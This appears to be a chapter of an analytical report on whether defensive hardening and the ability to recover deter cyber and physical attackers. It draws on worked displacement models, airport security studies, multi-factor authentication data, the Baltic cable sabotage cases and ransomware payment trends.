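*Beyond Denial*, a report for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that defence and resilience deter attackers much less than policymakers assume (Siebens, Pytlak and Scoggin, 2025). It still considers both essential and recommends spending more on them, but it criticises governments for treating them as a substitute for punishing attackers.

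Siebens and colleagues compare a failed cyberattack with a failed attack on a battlefield. An army that fails loses soldiers and equipment, which makes its next attack weaker. A hacker may lose a piece of code or a way into a system, but can try again for almost nothing. The next attempt may even be more likely to succeed, because the failed one revealed something about the defences. If they are right, k in the earlier formula is often close to zero, and p can rise with practice.

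This is persuasive for fraudulent emails that criminals send by the million, but less so for an intrusion that a skilled team has spent months preparing. Defenders also learn from attacks, and Libicki noted that a technique may fail tomorrow because it worked today. Siebens and colleagues call the extra cost of further attacks "apparently negligible" but give no figures.

Microsoft reportedly blocks 600 million attacks a day against its customers, and Google blocks more than 100 million attempts a day to trick people into giving away passwords and other information. Like the Pentagon's count of attempted intrusions in the previous section, these figures show both how many attacks defence can stop and how many it fails to discourage.

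Siebens and colleagues think that punishment is limited mainly by a lack of political resolve. Governments may keep quiet about a known culprit for diplomatic reasons, and those in South-East Asia, for example, may prefer to complain in private. States also avoid harsh penalties for spying because they spy too and don't want to suffer the same penalties.

Most governments also refuse to say which cyberattacks would provoke a response, hoping that uncertainty will make attackers cautious. Siebens and colleagues expect the opposite, because an attacker who doesn't know where the limit is can keep probing until somebody reacts. They think a government should first decide which behaviour it wants to deter, and that it will almost certainly fail if its answer is "everything" or "we don't know".

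American war games offer some support for the claim about resolve. Soesanto describes a 2011 Pentagon exercise in which the team playing the adversary launched cyberattacks before any conventional fighting. The leader of the other team's defence thought none of them warranted retaliation. That team also considered launching its own cyberattacks, but held back for fear of a nuclear response. In the 2013 exercise it again limited its cyber operations, this time to show restraint, although the two sides were already exchanging gunfire and the adversary had lost 20 aircraft. The adversary's team didn't understand the signal. A real government with angry voters might be less patient than the players in these games.

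Siebens and colleagues want governments to announce which acts they will punish, agree on standards of evidence, and say which laws an attacker has broken. They also want governments to then respond together, with sanctions, indictments, diplomatic penalties and other lawful measures. But Siebens and colleagues concede that countries accused in the past do not seem to have meaningfully changed their behaviour, and that the effect of sanctions needs more study. The British government admitted in its 2022 cyber strategy that its approach to deterrence, including sanctions, did not yet seem to have fundamentally changed attackers' calculations.

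They could reply that governments have never applied these penalties firmly or consistently enough. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, since any penalty that fails can be called too weak. It would help if they said how firm and consistent the penalties need to be.

Soesanto suggests that deterring hackers might require attacks on civilian infrastructure in peacetime, years of harassment against individual hackers and their families, and even assassinations. He acknowledges that many people would consider the attacks and harassment unlawful and morally despicable. If Soesanto is right, the lawful and proportionate penalties that Siebens and colleagues insist on would not be enough to deter hackers.

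Microsoft funded the Stimson project and supplied the figure of 600 million blocked attacks. The company sells both software that hackers attack and security products, so it benefits from the argument that private companies can't carry the burden alone and that governments must take the lead. But the report also recommends that companies build security into their products from the start, which puts some of the burden back on firms like Microsoft. The comparison with a physical battlefield can still be judged on its merits, regardless of the funding.

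Siebens and colleagues say that accountability, and therefore deterrence, becomes "nigh impossible" if a victim can't determine who was responsible. So even if they are right that denial deters poorly, their alternative can be used only against attackers someone can identify.

### Counting attacks that never happened

Denial has stopped many attacks, but nobody has shown how many attackers it has discouraged. Blagden's point that abandoned attacks leave no record applies to denial as much as to retaliation. A rising number of attacks doesn't prove that denial fails to deter, because the number might have risen faster without it.

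The number of attacks can rise even when better security deters most attackers, so the total alone doesn't show whether deterrence worked. Suppose 1,000 groups would each attack once a year if security were poor, and better security persuades 600 of them to give up. If the remaining 400 automate their work and each attack five times a year, the total doubles to 2,000.

The lack of a record also makes it hard to claim success. Few if any cyberattacks have been as severe as an armed attack, and some researchers take this as evidence that deterrence works. Soesanto calls that reasoning circular unless someone can explain why the attackers held back. They may have feared retaliation, expected to fail, or never wanted to attack.

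Siebens and colleagues are similarly cautious. They think very serious attacks may be rare because attackers expect consequences. The growing number of minor attacks may mean that current methods don't work, or that governments need to apply them for longer and more consistently.

Uribe and colleagues suggest that deterrence works differently for severe and minor attacks. Few adversaries have the skills for the most severe attacks, so investigators have fewer suspects and a threat of punishment is more believable. Minor attacks have far more possible culprits, and punishment plays little or no role in deterring them, so defenders have to rely on denial and other methods. But Uribe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how the number of capable adversaries falls as severity rises, and they expect more adversaries to become capable in future. Severe attacks would then become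 harder to attribute, and punishment would lose some of its advantage.

Spending figures don't show whether denial worked either. Soesanto says the available data show no correlation between investment in cybersecurity and the number or probability of breaches. But a bank has more to steal than a bakery, so it probably attracts more attackers and also spends more on security, which could hide a real benefit from the spending. Comparing similar organisations with different defences would be more informative.

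### What Congress asked for in 2025

Some American senators had also lost patience. In July 2025, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed requiring the Pentagon to write a strategy to "reestablish a credible deterrence" against cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, according to Defense One's *SASC to Pentagon* (2025). The committee's summary called for using "the full spectrum of military operations", as quoted by DefenseScoop. The version of the 2026 defence authorisation act that the full Senate passed on 9 October still required a deterrence strategy, according to GovWin's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Siebens and colleagues wrote their report partly to support that effort.

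Congress appears to have replaced the strategy with a study by the time President Trump signed the final act on 18 December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists Section 1543, which requires a study on raising the cost of cyberattacks on defence-critical infrastructure and reducing the incentives for them. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* also describes a study. The Pentagon could complete it without committing itself to any particular response to an attack, and Siebens and colleagues think such a commitment is missing.

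The White House was preparing its own national cybersecurity strategy when Trump signed the act. The Record reported that simplifying overlapping cybersecurity rules was due to be a main part of it. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had indicated another priority at his confirmation hearing earlier that year, when he said the United States must increase the cost and risk for hackers and the states behind them.

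## Does hardening stop attacks or move them elsewhere?

Hardening can force an attacker to spend more money or effort, as Cairncross wanted. It can also make the attack fail or lead the attacker not to try. Only a decision not to attack counts as deterrence.

Making attacks harder sometimes deters attackers. If better locks force a burglar to spend an hour on each house instead of ten minutes, he may give up burglary, break into fewer houses, or move on to a house with an old lock. The owner of the new lock would call that last outcome deterrence, but the burglary has only moved to a neighbour's house.

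### A worked example of displacement

Suppose an attacker who expects to stay anonymous, and so doesn't fear punishment, can attack one of two targets. Target A is worth 100 to the attacker and target B is worth 60. An attack on either costs 5 and has a 50% chance of success. With these invented numbers, the attacker expects a profit of 45 from A and 25 from B, and so chooses A.

A's owner now improves its defences until an attack has only a 20% chance of success. The expected profit from A drops to 15, and the attacker switches to B. If the defenders lose whatever the attacker gains, their expected loss falls from 50 to 30. Hardening has helped, but A's owner sees the attacks stop completely and will think it helped more than it did.

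| Chance that A falls | Chance that B falls | Profit from A | Profit from B | Attacker's choice | Defenders' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 45 | 25 | A | 50 |
| 20% | 50% | 15 | 25 | B | 30 |
| 20% | 20% | 15 | 7 | A | 20 |
| Below 5% | Below 8.3% | Below 0 | Below 0 | Neither | 0 |

The attacker switches to B once A's chance of falling drops below 30%. While B stays as it is, any money spent on making A safer than that is wasted, because the attacker has already left A. To deter the attacker from both targets, the defenders have to get A below 5% (5 divided by 100) and B below about 8.3% (5 divided by 60). A third target worth 20 would need to be below 25%. Less valuable targets need less protection, but there may be thousands of them.

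A displaced attack can also do more harm than the original would have. If B is a hospital whose failure would cause the public a loss of 150, moving the attacker from A to B raises the expected loss from 50 to 75.

### Metal detectors at airports

The classic evidence of displacement comes from aircraft hijackings. Airports in the United States and elsewhere installed metal detectors in January 1973. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) report in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* that hijackings fell steeply over the next three years while other kinds of hostage-taking rose. They think terrorists could easily switch between the two, since both can bring ransom, the release of prisoners and a lot of publicity. The switch seems to have increased casualties, because kidnappings in the 1970s killed and injured more people than hijackings did.

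Two trends can move in opposite directions by coincidence, so Enders and Sandler (1993) tested the connection with a statistical model in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*. Using quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988, they modeled the number of attacks of each type as depending on earlier numbers of every type, then estimated how six government policies had changed the pattern. They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats but increased kidnappings, barricade sieges and assassinations. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* says that other complicated operations, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings one for one.

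Enders and Sandler found something similar at American embassies. After the government fortified them in the 1970s and 1980s, terrorists attacked embassy grounds less often and attacked diplomats outside them more often.

Hijackers also learned to get past the detectors. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler point to a rise in hijackings between 1978 and 1981, when some hijackers used plastic guns. Others, who wanted asylum in Cuba, threatened to set themselves on fire with bottles of supposedly flammable liquid. In the worked example, this would mean that A's chance of falling had risen again.

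The evidence on this famous case is limited. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven with moderately rigorous evaluations of counterterrorism programmes. Five of these dealt with airport security, and CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention methods, summarises their combined results. Tighter airport security led to about six fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The reviewers found no statistically significant effect on all attacks combined.

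Displacement may not have cancelled the whole benefit, because the true total may have risen or fallen by an amount too small for the studies to detect. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they probably counted many of the same attacks. CrimeSolutions rates airport hardening as "promising" because it reduced hijackings, which would satisfy an airline, but a government also has to worry about kidnappings.

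Criminologists are less inclined to expect displacement. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, call it "far from inevitable" and say that it often depends on the details of the crime. The details would matter for hijackings because a group that wants its prisoners released can kidnap a diplomat instead, but kidnapping a diplomat would do little to help someone who wants to fly to Cuba. Research on crime prevention has also often found a "diffusion of benefits", in which crime falls even at places that nobody tried to protect.

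The airport results may also apply poorly to anonymous attackers because hijackers risked arrest as well as failure. A hijacker whose gun set off the metal detector was standing a few feet from a guard, and fear of arrest may have kept some hijackers away. Hackers risk far less by failing, so hardening a computer network probably deters fewer attackers than hardening an airport, and those it does deter can switch targets more easily.

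### Multi-factor authentication

Computer security studies are better at showing that hardening makes attacks fail. Multi-factor authentication requires users to prove their identity with something besides a password, such as a code from their phone. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) estimates how well this protects business accounts that use Microsoft's login service.

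Specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022 and identified those that intruders had entered. Since nobody could review every account, the researchers estimated the total with a method epidemiologists use when people underreport something, as hacked users often do. By this estimate, intruders got into about 1% of accounts without multi-factor authentication and 0.0079% of those with it, a reduction of 99.2%.

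All the researchers worked for Microsoft, which makes the login service and the authentication app they recommend instead of text messages. The comparison also wasn't randomised, and organisations that turn on multi-factor authentication probably take other precautions, which could explain some of the difference.

The researchers' other test partly deals with this problem. Among 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked, they found 7,861 that had multi-factor authentication and where attackers had definitely tried the leaked password. The extra check stopped 98.6% of these attacks. It failed 1.66% of the time when users received codes by text message, and about 1% when they used Microsoft's app. The attackers already had the right password, so the users' skill at choosing passwords can't explain the result.

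The attackers tried all 7,861 of these accounts. Multi-factor authentication kept most of them out but did not discourage them from trying, although the paper's title asks about "deterring" cyberattacks. Meyer and colleagues did not track where the attackers went next. They estimate that 99% of the accounts that intruders entered had no multi-factor authentication, which could mean that attackers look for easier accounts when they fail, or that they try every account and get into the unprotected ones.

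Login checks protect less well against attackers who choose their victims. Meyer and colleagues cite 2019 Google research that found multi-factor authentication and similar checks stopped all automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away their passwords), and 76% of targeted attacks.

Blocking 76% of attacks is less reassuring for an organisation than for a single user. If an attacker targets five employees of the same company, and each attack has an independent 24% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 75%. One compromised account may be enough to let the attacker into the company's network.

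### Systems with many good targets

Hardening achieves little when an attacker can find another target that is almost as good. Bier and Gutfraind (2019), in *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, propose a measure of this, which they call defensibility:

defensibility = (value left after an attack with defences − value left without them) ÷ value before any attack

In their main examples, a defended target is perfectly safe and the attacker can see which targets are defended, so the attacker destroys the most valuable undefended target.

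They first apply this to estimates of the property damage that terrorists might do in ten American urban areas. The total is $719 million, including $413 million in New York. If nobody defends anything, the attacker strikes New York, and 43% of the total value survives. If the defender protects New York, the attacker moves to Chicago and does $115 million of damage, so 84% survives. Displacement happens here too, but it doesn't matter much because an attack on Chicago does far less damage. Averaged over every level of defence, from one protected city to all ten, defensibility is 53%.

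The results are worse for ten large American airports, which Bier and Gutfraind value by number of departures. Chicago O'Hare, the busiest, has only about 1.5 times as many departures as Los Angeles, the next busiest, and average defensibility is 11%. They also invented a set of ten targets with similar values. Protecting the most valuable one moves the attacker from a target worth 719 to one worth 712. Average defensibility for this set is 2.5%, and most of that benefit comes only when nearly every target is protected.

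An electricity grid can have the same problem. *Methodology for identifying near-optimal interdiction strategies for a power transmission system* (Bier, Gratz and colleagues, 2007) simulates attacks on test grids designed by an association of electrical engineers. The attacker cuts the transmission line that carries the most electricity. The electricity then takes other routes, and the attacker cuts whichever line is now the busiest. The researchers also tried protecting the lines this method picked out.

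Bier and Gutfraind later summarised this work as showing that hardening even a significant percentage of a grid "may not dramatically diminish the damage" from an intelligent attack. That finding comes from simulations with a well-informed attacker, and one who didn't know which lines carried the most electricity would presumably do less damage. But it is a warning to any government that plans to protect its grid by listing the most important lines and hardening them one by one.

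### Why one firm's security depends on its neighbours

Intruders often get into one organisation through another, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that each target's defences protect only that target. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) shows how the risk of being breached through others can discourage everyone from investing in protection.

Their main example is airline baggage. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags, but it also carries bags transferred from other airlines. Kunreuther and Heal point to the bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. Somebody checked in the bag containing it at Malta, and the bag went through Frankfurt to London, where it was put on the Pan Am flight. Nobody inspected it at Frankfurt or Heathrow.

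Suppose a bomb would cost either of two airlines 1,000, and screening bags costs an airline 95. An airline that doesn't screen its own passengers' bags has a 10% chance of losing a plane to a bomb in one of them. It also has a 20% chance of receiving a bomb from the other airline if that airline doesn't screen.

If the other airline screens, screening removes an expected loss of 100 (10% of 1,000) and is worth the 95 it costs. But if the other airline doesn't screen, there is a 20% chance that a transferred bomb will cause the loss anyway. Screening is then worth only 80, so the airline won't pay 95 for it.

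| | Other airline screens | Other airline doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| Airline's expected cost if it screens | 95 | 295 |
| Airline's expected cost if it doesn't screen | 100 | 280 |

Each airline therefore wants to do what the other does. If both screen, each pays 95 and has no reason to stop. Neither has a reason to start screening if the other doesn't, although each then expects to lose 280. They could agree to screen and both be much better off, but each would need to trust the other to do it.

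Trust wouldn't be enough if screening cost 150. An airline would refuse to screen even if the other airline screened, because it would be paying 150 to avoid a loss of 100. Yet both airlines would be better off paying 150 each than losing 280 each. They spend too little because each ignores the danger its bags create for the other.

Computer networks can make the problem worse because a hacker who gets into one computer may be able to reach all the others, whereas a bomb destroys only one plane. With the same probabilities and ten computers, protecting one is worth only about 13 to its owner if the other nine are unprotected, compared with about 82 for one of ten airlines in the same position. As the number of unprotected computers grows, the value of protecting one more approaches zero.

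The model assumes that protection does nothing to stop an intruder arriving from a neighbour's computer. A firm that limits what its suppliers' accounts can do, or separates its important systems from the rest of its network, gets more protection for its money than the model predicts.

Kunreuther and Heal consider several ways to encourage investment. In the two-airline example, a tax of just over 15 on any airline that doesn't screen would make screening worthwhile whatever the other airline did. Airlines could also form an association whose members refuse bags from any airline that doesn't screen. Ordinary insurance doesn't solve the problem, because an insurer pays only for its own customer's losses and has no reason to reward that customer for protecting others. A single insurer that covered everyone would have a reason to do so. Governments can also require screening by law.

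Firms don't always spend too little on security, however. In *Network Security and Contagion*, Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar call the usual argument for underinvestment incomplete, because one firm's security can also substitute for another's. A firm may then respond to a neighbour's weak defences by spending more on its own. Similarly, a person gains more from a vaccine when fewer people around them have had it.

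Displacement can also lead firms to spend too much. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of a burglar who picks one of several identical houses at random. If there are ten houses, each has a 10% chance of being burgled. When one owner installs an alarm and puts up a sign, the burglar chooses among the other nine, whose risk rises to about 11%. If the neighbours respond by buying alarms too, some of their spending only shifts the risk to one another.

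Whether firms spend too much or too little therefore depends on what the money buys. Clearing malware from a company's network also protects everyone the company exchanges files with, so companies will tend to do too little of it. A company that merely looks like a harder target than its competitor may send the attacker to that competitor instead.

### Defending against many unknown attackers

Displacement matters less when attackers are numerous and unselective. If an automated program attacks both A and B, instead of one attacker choosing between them, the expected loss without extra defences is 50 at A and 30 at B. Hardening A to 20% reduces the total loss by 30, because the program was already attacking B. Against the selective attacker, the same improvement saved only 20.

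Bier and Gutfraind's model gives a similar result for attacks that strike its ten urban areas at random. With a single attack, average defensibility is below 9%, because the attack will probably hit somewhere undefended or not very valuable. With ten attacks, enough to hit every area, it rises to nearly 88%. Basic protection such as multi-factor authentication is therefore a good investment against bulk attacks that hit almost everyone, even if it deters none of the attackers, and the defender doesn't have to guess which victims they would prefer.

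Selective attackers are harder to prepare for, especially if the defender doesn't know what they want. Bier and Gutfraind use airports to illustrate this. A defender who cares about keeping flights running will protect O'Hare first. But if the attacker wants publicity and chooses the airport in the most populous area, the target will be Los Angeles, and protecting O'Hare achieves nothing. Average defensibility falls from 11% to about 5%.

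If the defender correctly guesses and protects the attacker's favourite target, the attacker may move to one that matters less to the attacker but more to the defender. A defence designed for one group's preferences may also do nothing against another group. When there are many unknown attackers, defenders are safer protecting the targets whose loss would do the most harm and favouring measures that cover many targets at once. Bier and Gutfraind note that border security, for example, can sometimes do more than hardening individual sites. Similarly, an email provider that blocks malicious messages for all its customers leaves attackers with fewer unprotected people to target.

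Hiding which targets are protected can also limit displacement. Kunreuther and Heal describe LoJack, a hidden device that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so they can't pick out the unprotected cars. If they know that some cars in the area have it, every car becomes riskier to steal. Kunreuther and Heal cite Ayres and Levitt, who estimated that an additional LoJack in a high-crime area could bring society benefits up to 15 times its cost. But the car's owner received less than a tenth of the benefit, and so had too little reason to buy one.

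LoJack works partly by leading the police to the thief, which is harder when the thief is a hacker in another country. A closer equivalent would be decoy files or accounts that look real and alert the defender when someone opens them. Intruders who know such traps are common have to be careful in every network, including those that have none.

Hardening helps little when a system has many valuable targets and a skilled attacker needs only one of them. Bier and Gutfraind suggest retaliation or effective emergency response when defensibility is low, but only emergency response is possible if the attacker cannot be identified.

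## Can the ability to recover deter an attacker?

Emergency response limits the harm from attacks that hardening fails to stop. It may also discourage some of them, because an attacker gains little from damage that the victim quickly repairs.

Suppose an attacker gains 10 for every day that a port stays closed, has an even chance of closing it, and spends 5 on the attempt. If the port needs ten days to reopen, the attacker expects a profit of 45. If it needs one day, the expected profit is zero. But faster recovery deters an attacker this way only if the attacker's gain depends on how long the port is closed, which isn't true of every attacker.

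### What recovery takes away from an attacker

Criminals who encrypt a company's files demand a ransom for the key, which a company with good backups doesn't need. Similarly, a government that cuts off a neighbour's electricity to win a concession needs the outage to last until the neighbour gives in.

Recovery can also spoil an attack in wartime if it comes soon enough. An army that needs a railway out of action for a month gains little if engineers repair it in a day, but the same repair comes too late if the army needs only six hours.

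The harm from an outage can also grow much faster than its length. Ridout (2016), in *Building a Comprehensive Strategy of Cyber Defense, Deterrence, and Resilience*, points out that two days without electricity only inconvenience most people, but a month or two could kill a significant number through starvation, disease and exposure. If the outage also stops the water supply, even two days could be dangerous.

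Recovery does little against espionage. A spy who has copied the plans for a fighter jet still has them after the victim restores its network, although locking the spy out prevents further theft.

Recovery helps only partly against mass killing, because nobody can undo the immediate deaths, though doctors and repair crews can prevent some of the later ones. An attacker who wants publicity, as at Pyeongchang, may need only a short outage, but a quick recovery can make the attack look feeble and shorten the news coverage.

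### Estonia

After the 2007 attacks on its government and bank websites, Estonia organised a volunteer cyber defence unit. It later put copies of important state records in a data centre in Luxembourg, where they would survive even an invasion of Estonia.

In August 2022 the Estonian government removed a Soviet tank monument from the border city of Narva, and attackers again flooded Estonian websites with traffic. Luukas Ilves, a senior official responsible for the country's digital services, called the attacks the most extensive since 2007. He said that nearly all the websites had stayed available and that the attacks had gone largely unnoticed in Estonia.

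Estonia's fifteen years of preparation did not deter these attackers, although it probably helped limit the damage. Killnet, a pro-Russian hacking group, claimed responsibility and said it had blocked more than 200 Estonian institutions. A group that wants publicity can announce a success even if the websites stay up, so keeping them running takes away only part of what it gains.

### Cables in the Baltic Sea

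Undersea cables are harder to repair than websites. In November 2024, two fibre-optic cables in the Baltic broke within two days of each other, more than 100 nautical miles apart, according to TechRadar's *US Marines head to the Baltic Sea to help NATO mission* (2026). Both were working again within about two weeks.

The next incident, on 25 December 2024, did more lasting damage. The Eagle S, a Cook Islands-flagged oil tanker sailing from Russia, dragged its anchor for about 90 km. EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026) recounts that Finnish authorities contacted the ship after it had damaged one cable. The crew gave them false information about the anchors, sailed on and damaged four more cables before Finnish forces boarded the ship.

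One of the five was Estlink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia. It was out of service for six months, and repairing all five cost at least €60 million, according to ABC Color's *Tribunal de apelación de Finlandia ordena reabrir el juicio contra el petrolero* (2026).

Finland had the ship and its officers but struggled to put the officers on trial. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case because it classed the damage as an "incident of navigation", which under the law of the sea only the ship's flag state or the officers' home countries could prosecute. The Court of Appeal disagreed in August 2026 and sent the case back for trial. *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the three officers had left Finland by then. No court has yet decided whether they are guilty.

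In January 2025, NATO responded to the cable incidents with Baltic Sentry, an operation to watch over the cables and pipelines. NATO says it now responds to suspicious incidents 17 times faster and that deliberate damage has become less common (ForUA, *Операція Baltic Sentry допомогла НАТО у 17 разів пришвидшити реакцію на загрози*, 2026). Even if the decline is real, it is little evidence about whether resilience deters attackers, because the operation combines denial with a better chance of punishment. A patrol that arrives sooner can stop a ship before it reaches the next cable and arrest the crew.

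The operation also didn't prevent another case. On 31 December 2025 the cargo ship Fitburg, sailing from St Petersburg to Israel, dragged its anchor chain for about 130 km. It crossed nine cables and a gas pipeline but damaged only two telecommunications cables. The court attributed the limited damage to chance, according to Helsinki Times' *Fitburg captain and boatswain sentenced to prison over Baltic Sea cable damage*.

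This time the prosecution got further. In November 2026 the Helsinki District Court sentenced the Russian captain to three and a half years in prison and the boatswain to two years and ten months. It also ordered them to pay about €1.9 million in damages (gCaptain, *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member*, 2026). Both men deny wrongdoing, and the captain plans to appeal.

The court found that "someone" had lowered the anchor while the ship was in Russian waters. Prosecutors didn't claim that the captain had ordered it. So even a conviction for sabotage did not establish who was behind the damage. If a government wanted the cables cut, it lost only the services of two sailors.

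Russia also appears to be preparing for attacks that leave less evidence. In the spring of 2026, British, Norwegian and American forces interrupted Russian vessels near Svalbard, according to The Insider's *NATO allies disrupt Russian preparations to disable Arctic undersea cables near Svalbard* (2026). The vessels were reportedly practising a way to disable undersea cables without revealing who did it.

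Svalbard has two parallel cables to the Norwegian mainland, so that traffic can switch to one if the other breaks. They have been in service since 2004, but they evidently didn't persuade Russia that practising there was pointless. A second cable is a good defence against accidental damage by a trawler, but a navy that can secretly disable one cable can probably disable both. The allies relied on a threat instead. They told Moscow that they knew about the technology, and Norway's defence minister said that attacks would be "detected and met with consequences".

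### Ukraine

Ukraine knows who is attacking it, so it can show whether recovery discourages an attacker who isn't hiding.

In October 2022 Russia began a campaign of missile and drone strikes on the Ukrainian power grid. Repair crews restored enough of it that by April 2023 Ukraine was exporting electricity again. Russia resumed large-scale strikes in the spring of 2024 and has continued them since. The first campaign had concentrated on substations, which engineers can often patch up with spare equipment. In 2024 Russia hit more power stations, which take much longer to rebuild. An attacker can also move from targets that are quick to repair to targets that are slow to repair, a form of displacement that the previous section didn't consider.

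In December 2023, hackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and about 24 million customers lost service. The company took about eight days to restore it fully. Ukraine's security service blamed Sandworm, the GRU unit that had attacked the Pyeongchang Olympics.

Ukraine's ability to restore power has probably denied Russia the collapse it hoped for, but hasn't persuaded it to stop attacking. One reason may be that even when power is restored, each strike has made Ukraine use up air-defence missiles, transformers and money that it needs elsewhere. Nobody can tell whether Russia would have attacked more or less if Ukraine had been slower to recover.

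### Ransomware

Ransomware is the closest thing to a test of whether the ability to recover deters attackers. The attackers want money, there are thousands of attacks, and a victim that can restore its files from backups has less reason to pay. Many of the criminals are also anonymous or out of reach of the police.

Fewer ransomware victims now seem to pay. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that 78.9% of victims paid in 2022, about 63% in 2024 and 28% in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*. Among clients of Coveware, which helps victims respond to attacks, the share fell from around 85% in 2019, according to Briefly's *No one pays ransomware demands anymore*, to 19% by the second quarter of 2026, according to a Coveware specialist interviewed for ASCII.jp's *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026). He credited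 backups and investment in security.

A survey by the security company Sophos, *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), found no such decline. Among victims whose data the attackers had encrypted, 48% paid the ransom, close to the average of the previous four years.

| Estimate by | Victims counted | Earlier share that paid | Latest share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | Victims of ransomware generally | 78.9% (2022) | 28% (2025) |
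| Coveware | Its own clients | About 85% (2019) | 19% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Sophos | Survey respondents with encrypted data | About 50% (four-year average) | 48% (2026) |

These figures can all be right, because attackers increasingly steal data and threaten to publish it. Backups are useless against that threat, but victims who face only that threat seldom pay. In Coveware's cases from the second quarter of 2026, 15% of them paid. Suppose the payment rate stays at 50% for victims whose data is encrypted and 15% for those who face only a threat of publication. If the second group grows from 10% to 60% of all victims, the overall payment rate falls from 46.5% to 29%, even if nobody's backups have improved.

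Victims also have other reasons not to pay. Criminals often break their promises, and the Coveware specialist knew of one victim who had paid eight times. MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid a group called The Gentlemen to delete stolen data. The group later started listing MIP's clients on its website to get ransoms from them too, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026). In late 2025 Coveware credited police and lawyers, as well as people who prevent attacks and limit their effects, for the fall in payments, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*.

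The lower payment rate, whatever its cause, hasn't reduced the number of attacks. Chainalysis counted 50% more attacks in 2025 than in 2024. Between July and September 2026, ransomware groups listed 2,830 victims on their websites, a quarterly record, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). The number of active groups rose from 91 to 117 in three months.

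Criminals have a reason to exaggerate these numbers. The research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks in the same quarter, but the victims had confirmed only 247 of them. One group appears to have published a batch of old cases at once. False claims would also make the payment rate look too low if researchers counted the supposed victims as not having paid.

Attackers have adapted to falling payment rates in several ways. One is to ask for more from the victims who do pay. For every 100 attacks and 63 payments in 2024, the Chainalysis figures imply 150 attacks and 42 payments in 2025. Yet total revenue barely changed because the median payment more than quadrupled to nearly $60,000, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Among Coveware's clients, the median payment reached $400,000 in the third quarter of 2026.

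Some groups choose victims that hold more sensitive data. One called Silent Ransom steals confidential records from large law firms, and its threats to publish them pushed the average payment Coveware recorded to almost $1.9 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to the company's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026).

Data theft also takes less work than encryption. In *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026), a Nord Security researcher says that one group can now hit many victims at once with far less effort, which is probably a large part of why attacks keep rising. In the earlier formula, backups reduced g, but attackers responded by reducing k, so the business can stay profitable even when few victims pay.

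Other explanations for the rise don't involve backups. Comparitech suggests that AI is helping attackers work faster and on a larger scale. Nord Security thinks that police operations suppressed ransomware in 2025 and that the market is now recovering, but this is hard to reconcile with the 50% rise that Chainalysis found that year. Attacks might have risen even faster without backups, so recovery may still deter some criminals. But the figures show that a large fall in the payment rate isn't enough to make ransomware decline.

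### Do attackers notice resilience?

Ransomware groups can learn more easily than most attackers how resilient their victims are, because they soon find out who pays. Someone planning to attack a power grid for the first time has to guess how quickly the operators could restore it. If the attacker overestimates the speed of recovery, resilience deters more than it should, but an attacker who expects a month-long blackout will go ahead even if the real one would last a day.

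Defenders can try to correct this by advertising their ability to recover. Ridout quotes the head of an American electricity company who said that his industry could run the grid manually if hackers disabled its control computers. An attacker may not believe such a statement until the operators have done it.

In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and operators restored it by hand within about six hours. Their ability to recover did not deter a second attack a year later, when hackers blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The hackers may have been testing their tools, in which case a short outage was enough for their purpose.

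A convincing demonstration can also help the attacker. If a water company shows how it would keep pumping during a cyberattack, it may reveal where it keeps its spare controllers and which pumping stations have none. It could instead publish only how long its drills took and let an independent inspector confirm the result. That would reveal less, but it would also give a sceptical attacker less reason to believe the company could keep pumping.

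### Learning to live with attacks

The ability to recover can make attacks easier to tolerate without making them less frequent. If a company can restore its files in a day, its directors may accept a yearly attack as a normal part of business, and a government may see no reason to confront the country that shelters the hackers, who would then have even less to fear.

Ridout sees an effect in the opposite direction. He concedes that resilience "may not scare an adversary", but thinks it makes the defender less fearful and gives leaders time to find out who was responsible before they retaliate. A government whose hospitals are without power is under pressure to strike someone quickly. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether leaders use the extra time to investigate.

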